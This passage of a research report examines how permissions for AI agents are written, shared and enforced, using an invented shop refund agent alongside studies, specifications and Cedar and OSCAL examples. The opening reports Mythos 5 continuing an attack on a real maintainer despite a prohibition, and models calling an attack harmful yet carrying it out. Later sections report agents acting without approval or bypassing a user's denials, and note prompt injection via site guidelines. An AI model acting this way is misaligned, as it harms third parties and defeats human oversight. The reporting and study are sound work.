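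This behaviour can therefore occur without a false claim about internet access. But AISI's agents had no explicit limits either, so we can't tell from this incident alone whether a rule would have stopped them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this in a simulation of the same attack. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

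The prohibition worked far better than the 16 facts had, but it still failed in about one sample in eight. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where they might affect the model more than they do in a summary.

They also asked the models directly about the attack. With enough of the edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. An agent can therefore understand its permission record and still not follow it, so an auditor learns little from asking the agent what it may do. The shop's refund agent, for example, could correctly answer "$150" and then pay out $400.

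### METR's investigation

METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Anthropic said in its September assessment that it had signed an agreement with METR, with an initial term of eight weeks that the two can extend. METR has since published other work on Anthropic, separate from its investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on that risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

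The prompt and the network configuration show that "no internet access" was false, but not why the firms misunderstood each other or why the models carried on. The agreement therefore gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the relevant models, which would allow it to repeat the resampling experiments. AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR for an independent review.

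The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to look further back than the test itself and establish what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic's inquiry shows why training records matter. The company had omitted some exercises from Mythos 5's final training that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, and nobody could have discovered the omission from a prompt.

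Anthropic describes access to its own transcripts and staff but does not mention access to Irregular's. To determine whether one scenario or several had an open connection, METR would probably also need Irregular's configuration history and the messages in which the two firms agreed on the test setup.

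## Permission files that websites and software projects publish for agents

Anthropic could rewrite its prompts because it controlled both the models and the tests. Website owners don't control visiting agents, which strangers build and run. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, which lists what agents may do there. In this case, the shop owns the website, and the visiting agent belongs to a customer instead of the shop.

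### What the file contains

The file sits at a standard address on the site, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, and a link in a page's code can point agents to a different file for that page. Marro and colleagues give it four fields:

- "metadata" holds the format's version, the date of the last update and the author.
- "resource_rules" covers what an agent may do to particular parts of a page.
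- "action_guidelines" holds sentences about broader behaviour, each marked MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT.
- "api" points to interfaces that agents should use instead of clicking, such as an MCP server.

Each resource rule specifies an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, the page element it applies to, and whether the action is allowed. Optional modifiers can limit how often an agent takes the action, restrict it to certain hours or require a person's approval.

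The specification on GitHub, LAS-WG's *agent-permissions.json*, comes from the same working group as the paper but adds a required fifth field, "strict", which determines whether agents may do things that no rule mentions. A file written from the paper alone would therefore fail the specification's validity check, and agents should then treat the file as absent.

An invented file for the shop might look like this:

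```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": false,
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#place-order",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    },
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#refund-form",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
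        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 86400 }
      }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Request a refund for goods that arrived undamaged."
    }
  ]
}
```

| Part of the file | The shop | The agent's developer | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last updated | When staff last revised the rules | Whether a saved copy is out of date | Which version applied to a disputed order, if anyone kept it |
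| "strict": false | Agents can browse freely | Let through any action that no rule mentions | Anything unlisted was permitted |
| Order button | Customers approve what they buy | Pause before this click and ask the user | Needs the developer's log to see whether anyone approved |
| Refund form | No flood of refund requests | Stop after two submissions in 24 hours | Needs to know how many copies of the agent were running, since each has its own limit |
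| Guideline on damage | The returns policy covers agents too | Add the sentence to the prompt | Needs evidence about the lamp, which no log of clicks contains |

Even the rule about the order button, which looks the firmest, has two gaps. The specification treats clicking a button and submitting a form as separate actions, so an agent that submits the order form directly doesn't trigger the rule, and because "strict" is false, it needs no approval. The rule also stops working if a web designer renames the button, because it then matches nothing. Setting "strict" to true would close both gaps, but the shop would have to list every action it wants to allow, even scrolling.

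### Strict rules and loose guidelines

Software can enforce the resource rules. Most web agents control a browser through a separate program, which can compare each click with the file and block the forbidden ones. The program can't enforce the guideline about damaged goods, because it has no information about the condition in which they arrived. LAS-WG's *Agent Permissions Python Library* therefore checks planned actions against the resource rules and turns the guidelines into prompt text for the model to interpret.

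Even the strict part is enforced only in agents whose developers have installed such a check. The shop's server will accept an unapproved order unless the shop has separately programmed it to refuse. The file therefore doesn't change a visiting agent's effective authority on the site.

The strict order-button rule and the looser guideline about refunds cover different things, and everyone shares both. The combination therefore only partly resembles Star and Griesemer's idea of an object that is weakly structured when shared and strongly structured in local use. In their example, Grinnell's map of life zones added detail to the same outline of California that the collectors used.

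One of the tools that Marro and colleagues built comes closer to the theory. A site owner gives it a policy in plain language, such as "don't let agents register an account", and it searches the site for the relevant elements and writes the rules. This turns a loose statement into a detailed local one, a step Star considered essential. But a resource rule has no field for the policy behind it, and the specification doesn't let anyone add one. An auditor can't tell why the order button needs approval, and a designer who renames the button isn't told that a policy depended on it. The format currently puts what are mostly two documents in one file. A field linking each rule to the policy it implements would bring them closer to being one object.

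Developers also can't safely let their agents follow every guideline. A dishonest shop could write "MUST add the two-year warranty to every order", and an agent that obeyed would spend its user's money on the warranty. Marro and colleagues accept that guidelines can carry prompt injection and advise developers to treat them as untrusted text. This advice is sensible, but each developer must then decide which of a site's guidelines to follow, and the site's owner won't know which ones they chose.

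### The precedent of robots.txt

The proposal is modeled on robots.txt, a text file that websites have used since 1994 to ask crawlers (programs that collect pages for search engines and other uses) to stay out of certain areas. Compliance has always been voluntary. IETF's *RFC 9309*, the current standard, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that these are "not a form of access authorization".

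Marro and colleagues argue that it worked anyway, because the major search engines consistently followed it and sites could tolerate the few crawlers that didn't. They concede that programs built to gather as much data as possible often ignore it. They conclude that a voluntary file can help parties coordinate if they already have a reason to cooperate, but can't give them that reason.

Marro and colleagues think many agent developers have a reason to follow a site's permission file. Sites that can't tell a helpful agent from a harmful one tend to block both, and there is good evidence of this among online shops. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two automated visitors that openly identified themselves. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and among retail sites the share was 29%. If a site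 could instead admit agents that follow its file, their developers would gain access and the site would gain customers. Marro and colleagues don't expect this to appeal to sites that depend on advertising, which need human visitors. They also hope that popular agent software will check the file by default, so that developers would have to deliberately choose to ignore it.

The precedent looks weaker for agents than for search engines. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up test sites and recorded how AI services fetched pages to answer users' questions. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's service had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's service and none they could attribute to xAI's, which presented itself as an ordinary browser. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" when a person starts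 the request. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the results don't show which services would obey a ban, though a service that never reads the file can't be following it.

In the same tests, none of the services acted on Retry-After, a standard message from a web server telling a program to wait before trying again. The shop's limit of two refund requests a day would also depend on voluntary compliance.

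Robots.txt files can also differ from what a site's owner wants. The IETF mailing list message *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* describes technicians who block crawlers because of a temporary problem and never lift the block. One such block covered public-domain material at the Library of Congress. The writer repeatedly discussed it with a deputy librarian, who couldn't get it removed even though it didn't reflect the library's policy. A file with rules for individual buttons would need more upkeep than robots.txt and could go wrong in more ways.

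### A file that binds nobody

Under its specification, agent-permissions.json is "advisory and non-binding". Agents must stay within its permissions only "if they claim to honor this format", so a developer can avoid the obligation by making no claim. The file also leaves no evidence of who complied.

Marro and colleagues reply that they left enforcement out on purpose, because small sites couldn't afford it and because the technology for it will keep changing, whereas a list of permissions can stay the same. A site that wants enforcement can add its own, based on the rules in the file. Its firewall would then check whether a visitor is following those rules, instead of only checking whether the visitor is a machine.

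This works only for rules whose violation the site can detect. The shop can detect that a visitor clicked a forbidden button, though it still has to work out that the visitor was an agent. It can't tell whether a customer approved an order, because approved and unapproved clicks look identical to its server, and it can't easily tell whether ten refund requests came from one copy of an agent or from five. Some developers also prefer not to identify their agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a retailer that won an injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce that an AI agent was active. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

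The reply is even weaker on evidence. The specification asks agents to log violations of the guidelines, with an error for a breach of MUST NOT and a warning for a breach of SHOULD NOT. It doesn't ask them to show the log to the site, and an agent that misunderstands a guideline can break it without logging a violation.

Other systems could supply some of the missing evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses cryptographically signed records of what a shopper authorized, and the shop could refuse orders that come without one. However, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that such signatures don't show that the contents of the cart matched the shopper's request.

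### Adoption since January 2026

By December 2026 agent-permissions.json seems to have attracted few users, if any. This is an inference from its absence, since published surveys of the web don't appear to count it. In April, Jesus and Morrison reported Cloudflare's scan of sites drawn from the 200,000 most visited domains (*Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). Of these sites, 78% had a robots.txt file, mostly written for search engines. Two newer formats that describe a site's tools and interfaces to agents appeared on fewer than 15 sites between them. Jesus and Morrison don't describe agent-permissions.json among their standards, and it is also missing from Lumar's *Access*, a vendor's list of files that set out what agents may do with a site's content.

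Competing proposals have since appeared. *IntentWeb AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) describes a similar file that adds risk levels, consent requirements and audit rules. *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents*, a forum post by the makers of the OpenTerms format, announces a registry with entries for 511 services. Google's Chrome team is taking a different route with WebMCP, which InfoQ (2026) describes as giving agents a better interface to a site. If sites offer agents proper tools, rules about which buttons to click will matter less. Marro and colleagues also regard a direct interface as nearly always preferable to clicking.

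### Evidence that a reviewer can inspect

Open-source software projects are in a stronger position than websites, because a change enters the project only when a maintainer accepts it. But coding agents can produce changes faster than maintainers can check them. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the Agent Governance Manifest for this problem. This file in the project's repository states how risky each part of the code is and what evidence a contributor must supply to change it.

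Suppose the shop's refund tool were open source and a contributor proposed raising its $500 check to $5,000. The project could classify the file containing that check as critical. The contributor's agent would then draft an evidence package listing the affected files, the tests it ran, their results and anything missing. The contributor would confirm responsibility for the package, and a maintainer would compare it with the manifest before deciding. Contributors don't have to share their prompts or the model's reasoning.

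Gao and colleagues call a change packaged with its evidence a "governable boundary object". The term fits this package better than it would fit agent-permissions.json, because the contributor uses the package as a checklist and the maintainer uses the same package to decide whether to accept the change.

They first examined 50 public GitHub repositories, chosen to cover different kinds of project. Of these, 58% had a file of instructions for coding agents, but the files mostly explained how to build and test the software. Only 4% asked for particular evidence with AI-made or high-risk changes. No project had a single arrangement that covered risk, evidence, responsibility and review together. That last result partly reflects how such an arrangement was defined, because the definition closely matches what the manifest provides.

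In the main experiment, 15 people with technical backgrounds each reviewed five invented changes with the help of an AI agent. For some changes they got ordinary materials, such as the code and test output, and for others they also got the manifest's risk summaries and evidence reports. Reviews exactly matched the project's assigned risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 cases with only the ordinary ones, where errors typically understated the risk. Participants rated the support from the manifest's materials 6.14 out of 7, against 3.27 for the ordinary ones.

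The gap in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary materials didn't include the project's risk levels and reviewers using them had to guess a classification that the others could read. The experiment shows that reviewers often can't work out a project's risk levels from the code, which is a good reason to write them down, but not that the manifest helps reviewers find faulty code.

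Another 15 people tried the contributor's side and completed 45 tasks. All 45 final packages gave the correct risk level and review status, and 41 also passed a strict format check. In every task, the agent drafted the package and then paused for the person to confirm it. Only the confirmation and the package's stage changed between the draft and the final version, so nobody altered the evidence. The evidence may have needed no correction, but the record would look the same if people had confirmed it without reading it.

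Both experiments used prepared tasks, so they can't show whether volunteers on a real project would accept the extra work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the manifest can't by itself stop a contributor from inventing evidence, and they suggest adding signatures or automated checks where the risk justifies it. A suspicious maintainer can rerun the tests that a contributor reports, but the shop has no equivalent way to check that a customer approved an order.

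## Experiments with people who write and approve permission rules

Several studies have examined how well people understand the rules they write and the requests they approve, more directly than the evidence-package experiments did. Participants often approved actions that nobody had asked the agent to take, and writing rules in advance didn't prevent this.

### Standing rules compared with prompts

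A rule written in advance ought to control an agent better than a series of prompts, because the user can decide calmly and software then applies the decision every time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

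Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant:

- In the approval group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the automatic-review group of 44 people, a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- In the rules group, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

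| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but they didn't reliably save time within a single day.

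Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original randomized sample, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

### Why the rules gave weaker protection

Most of the rules postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Across the rules group, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "do it automatically" rules allowed 15. The other 199 prompted the participants for a decision, and the participants approved 133.

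That isn't a full explanation, because the approval group also saw a prompt for every overreach action and approved far fewer. Part of the difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for a category no longer received prompts for it, which left the remaining prompts to people who were perhaps more permissive. But the 40% blocking rate already includes everything that "never" stopped, and it is still the lowest of the three. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected and relaxed, but Yan's data can't show whether they did.

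The approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61% without the call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everybody allowed and which was arguably harmless. A more serious objection is that "overreach" here means only that the task didn't require the action, and someone may sincerely want $12 travel insurance once it is offered. Participants' answers to questions about similar actions before the day began give some indication of what they wanted. In 56 cases, a person in the rules group had answered "never" to the matching question and later received a prompt, and in 24 of those they approved the action. They may have reconsidered or clicked without much thought.

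"Ask me first" was often a sensible choice because the categories were so broad. Banning all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, while allowing it would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Yan suggests that rules about amounts or recipients might be easier to commit to, but didn't test any. The shop's $100 refund limit is one such rule. Breadth doesn't fully explain the choice, though. Both actions that read private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants, who couldn't have known this in advance, chose "ask me first".

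Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A deployer therefore can't judge a set of rules by how confident its staff feel about them.

People also misjudge requests for data. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share with a tool. Five of the questions included data that the tool didn't need, and every question came with a warning about unnecessary requests. No participant gave the right permission every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the data types. Participants shared about 78% of the unneeded items that they thought the tool needed, and 38% of those that they correctly identified as unneeded. They also withheld Social Security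 numbers in 46.3% of the cases where the task required them.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a user's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could spare people many prompts, but it learns from their choices, and they often allow more than the task needs.

### Prompt fatigue and the 93% figure

Prompt fatigue, or approval fatigue, sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. As evidence, papers on agent security often cite the statistic that users approve 93% of prompts, which Parkinson and colleagues attribute to "one vendor". The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent. The post gives neither the number of prompts nor the period they cover. On its own, the figure doesn't show that anyone was inattentive, because most of the commands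 were probably safe to approve.

Stronger evidence followed in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, but users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Users evidently push back when they have something substantial to read. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

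Auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% is still consistent with fatigue. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

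The people who approved every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of those concerned overreach, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so the effect of better wording alone is unclear.

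Tired users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. Although it looks narrow, a rule that allows Python is nearly equivalent in practice to one that allows any command, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

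Auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on, but leaves them in the user's settings file. An auditor who finds "allow Python" in the file can't tell whether the agent could run any script without review, because that depends on which mode the agent was in that day.

### How programmers picture an agent's permissions

Even programmers, who know what a command does, may not fully understand how their AI agent behaves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Different people answered in different formats, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the interviewees, who talked about it at length, admitted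 to gaps that a survey answer can easily hide. They understood the outputs and changes they could see, but were much less sure how the agent decides when to ask for permission or what happens to their data.

Lacking a full picture, people rely on rules of thumb when they grant permissions. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access and 69.2% were less willing to allow deletions. About 62% would never give an agent sensitive data. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee used to worry about permissions, but "after a while" the requests looked alike and the worry stopped.

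Several interviewees had agents that stayed within their permissions and still did too much. One programmer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. A list of accessible folders would have been accurate, but it would have left out the task, which was the limit the programmer cared about.

"Deny" was also ambiguous. An interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separating "not this action" from "not this approach". A manager who denies the refund agent's $400 request may mean that the amount needs another look, or that the customer should get no refund. If the software records only that someone denied a call for $400, the agent could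 reasonably try $100 next.

The survey also asked what people wanted beyond allowing and denying:

- 57.9% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done.
- 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.
- 47.7% wanted the agent's activity to be more transparent.
- 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed.

These wishes are hard to reconcile with the finding that 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much text. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make consequential actions easier to find and show in the prompt whether an action can be undone. A complete log may be more useful to an auditor, who has time to search it, than to the programmer who asked for it.

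### From a setting on the screen to enforcement

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and divides the process into three steps: a user specifies a rule, the system derives an internal version from it, and something then enforces that version. Even an attentive user sees only the beginning of this process.

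| Step | What the 21 systems do | What a user may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Six accept plain language and five offer fixed choices such as "always" or "never". Five others offer no way to state a rule | Rules that the system guessed from the user's request |
| Derivation | Nine can use the user's rule exactly as written. Others have a model translate it or predict one | Whether the internal version means the same thing |
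| Enforcement | Twelve use ordinary software or the user's own decision. Others rely on a model's judgement or on code that a model wrote | Whether the same action would get the same answer tomorrow |

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 systems: little effort for the user, a formally defined rule, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

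Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. They selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, a label that would lead any user to expect Claude to ask first, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the call was sent marked as needing no approval. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

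The other agents had different gaps. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder when a user reopened an old session, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex made automatic review more visible by showing it as a setting, off by default, but users couldn't turn it on for individual tools. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

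### One refund rule in plain language and in Cedar

The shop's own rule would be most likely to change during the derivation step. Suppose the handbook contains this rule: "The support agent may refund up to $100 per order for goods that arrived damaged. A supervisor must approve anything larger." The shop wants software to enforce it, so someone has to rewrite it in a formal language.

Cedar is an open-source language for such rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. AWS offers a gateway that compares each of an agent's tool calls with a set of Cedar policies before the call reaches the tool. With simplified names, a plausible translation would be:

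```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Account::"shop"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

| Handbook | Cedar policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The support agent" | The agent's identity | Anything that signs in as the agent counts as the agent |
| "up to $100" | An amount of at most 100 | The currency has gone, so if the tool counts in cents, the limit is $1 |
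| "per order" | Nothing | Every call gets a fresh $100 |
| "for goods that arrived damaged" | Nothing | An intact lamp qualifies |
| "A supervisor must approve anything larger" | Nothing | The gateway refuses larger refunds and no supervisor hears of them |
| Nothing | Refusal of anything that no policy permits | The agent can't look up an order through the gateway until someone writes a policy for that too |

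Some of the losses occur because the gateway has access to limited information. According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, an ordinary policy can refer to the arguments of the tool call but not to other facts about the situation. The shop could add a "reason" argument to its refund tool and require it to equal "damaged", but this would check only what the agent typed, and an auditor might mistake it for a check on the lamp itself. Limits that span several calls, such as a running total, need a separate language, which AWS describes in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The two handbook sentences could therefore be translated into two formal languages and still lack the condition about damage.

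A reader can also misjudge a correct policy by reading it alone. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, the gateway allows a call if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. If last year's holiday policy still permits refunds up to $150, the new policy changes nothing, and the agent can go on refunding $150. To make $100 a real ceiling, the shop would have to forbid larger amounts:

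```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 100 };
```

It is easy to make a small mistake even in a short rule. AWS's own example requires refunds to be "$500 or less", but the policy beneath it allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Language models can now write the formal version, and several systems check the result. In AWS's system, software first confirms that the policy refers to real tools and arguments, then analyses its logic for problems. The program in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) checks syntax and looks for contradictions. The refund policy would pass these checks, because a policy that has lost a condition is still valid and consistent.

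Finding a lost condition requires comparing the rule with the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each requirement has at least one formal rule that represents it. Another method is to translate the formal rule back into plain language and compare the result with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this caught 26 of 31 translation errors. The five it missed dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Writing "Refund up to $100 per order" without the words about damage is the same kind of error.

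Consequence rules like those in Yan's study also need translating, because someone has to decide which tools count as "deleting something". Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools by their names, descriptions and arguments. With a "never" rule in force, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. These errors didn't affect the results of the experiment with participants, which used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand.

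The extraction system keeps each formal rule with the sentence it came from, a feature that would suit a shared permission record. The shop's manager knows that damage matters but may not read Cedar, and an engineer who does has never seen the handbook. With both versions side by side, either could ask why one is shorter. This would support the back-and-forth that Star looked for in a boundary object.

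### Evidence about deployers and auditors

No participant in these studies did the job of the shop's compliance officer or auditor. Yan excluded people from the software industry, Wu and colleagues recruited members of the public online, and Salerno and colleagues spoke to programmers about their own tools. Michael and Roesner deliberately left out systems that apply one policy to every user, the kind a shop needs. They point out that a customer-service agent's permissions can't depend on any one customer's wishes.

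The findings about fatigue probably carry over best. An employee who approves refunds all afternoon is in much the same position as Anthropic's testers, and may be just as likely to miss one bad request after 50 good ones.

The findings about writing rules are less certain to apply to a compliance officer, who has more than a few minutes, can consult colleagues and can try a rule on a test account before anyone relies on it. The officer also doesn't depend on the agent for something like a ride to the airport, so a "never" rule inconveniences them less. As a result, officers could write firmer rules than Yan's participants did, or rules so strict that the support staff look for ways around them.

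## Security plans shared by cloud providers, US agencies and assessors

Those experiments did not include compliance officers or outside assessors. Both groups have long shared security documents in FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking cloud services. A cloud provider documents its security measures, an independent assessor tests them, and a federal agency relies on the documents and test results when it decides whether to use the service. These roles closely match those of an AI agent's developer, auditor and deployer.

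Before FedRAMP began in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Dudley and Burke explain in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, that the programme's principle was "do once, use many times". Once a service had passed, other agencies could skip most of the review.

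### The plan, the duty matrix and the assessor's tests

The central document has traditionally been the system security plan, in which the provider describes its system and explains how it meets each required control. A control is a security requirement from a catalog that the standards agency NIST maintains. Control AC-6, which requires least privilege, covers both users and programs that act for them, so it already applies to agents.

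Suppose the shop belongs to a federal museum and the builder sells the refund agent as a cloud service. The builder writes the security plan but can't meet AC-6 alone, because the museum supplies the token for the payment company. A duty matrix, which FedRAMP has called a customer responsibility matrix, shows who does what for each control. For AC-6, it might require the builder to reject any refund above $500 and the museum to supply a token that allows only refunds. The builder can also inherit a control from another provider, such as physical security from the data centre that hosts the agent.

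Unlike the Model Context Protocol's "destructive" label, the matrix names the party that has to act.

Before testing, the assessor writes a plan that lists the controls to review, the parts of the system to examine and the tasks involved. The assessor then records what the tests found. The provider lists unresolved problems, with deadlines for fixing them, in a document officially called a "plan of action and milestones". The arrangement is awkward in one respect, because the provider chooses and pays the assessor.

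### One control in seven linked documents

In 2016 NIST and FedRAMP began to develop OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, so that software could read these documents. OSCAL has seven main kinds of document, most of which import another. The links below follow Iorga's NIST lecture *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models*. The entries for the refund agent are invented.

| Document | Who writes it | Entry on least privilege | Link |
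|---|---|---|---|
| Control catalog | NIST | AC-6: only the access that assigned tasks require | Defines the identifier "ac-6" |
| Profile | FedRAMP | AC-6 applies to this class of service | Imports the catalog |
| Component definition | The refund tool's maker | The tool rejects any call above $500 | Cites "ac-6" |
| System security plan | The agent builder | How the whole service meets AC-6, and what the museum must do | Imports the profile |
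| Assessment plan | The assessor | Try one refund of $501, then two of $450 on one order | Imports the security plan |
| Assessment results | The assessor | The tool refused $501 but paid $450 twice | Imports the assessment plan |
| List of open fixes | The agent builder | Add a limit per order by 1 March | Imports the security plan and takes open risks from the results |

Two sorts of identifier hold this together. "ac-6" is a short name that everyone takes from the catalog. Individual entries also have UUIDs, long strings that are unique to one item, which Dark Wolf's *My Personal Level Up* compares to Social Security numbers. An abridged entry from the builder's security plan might look like this, with short invented identifiers in place of real UUIDs:

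```json
{
  "uuid": "entry-41",
  "control-id": "ac-6",
  "by-components": [
    {
      "component-uuid": "refund-tool-07",
      "description": "The tool rejects any single refund above $500.",
      "export": {
        "responsibilities": [
          {
            "uuid": "duty-12",
            "description": "Supply a token that allows only refunds."
          }
        ]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

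The last part is the duty matrix in machine-readable form. The museum can cite "duty-12" in its own security plan and explain which token it supplied. Because everyone uses the same identifiers for the requirements, the assessor can attach the two $450 refunds to AC-6 without having read the museum's handbook, and a museum employee can find the result without having seen the tool's code.

However, the identifier doesn't establish whether a $500 limit satisfies AC-6. That depends on which access the task needs, which someone who understands refunds has to judge. Software also can't detect a false description by following links. NIST says OSCAL can identify changes anywhere in the linked documents, which can then trigger a new assessment. But if the builder raises the limit to $5,000 in the tool's code without updating the description, the links remain valid and no document changes.

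### What happened with Microsoft's GCC High

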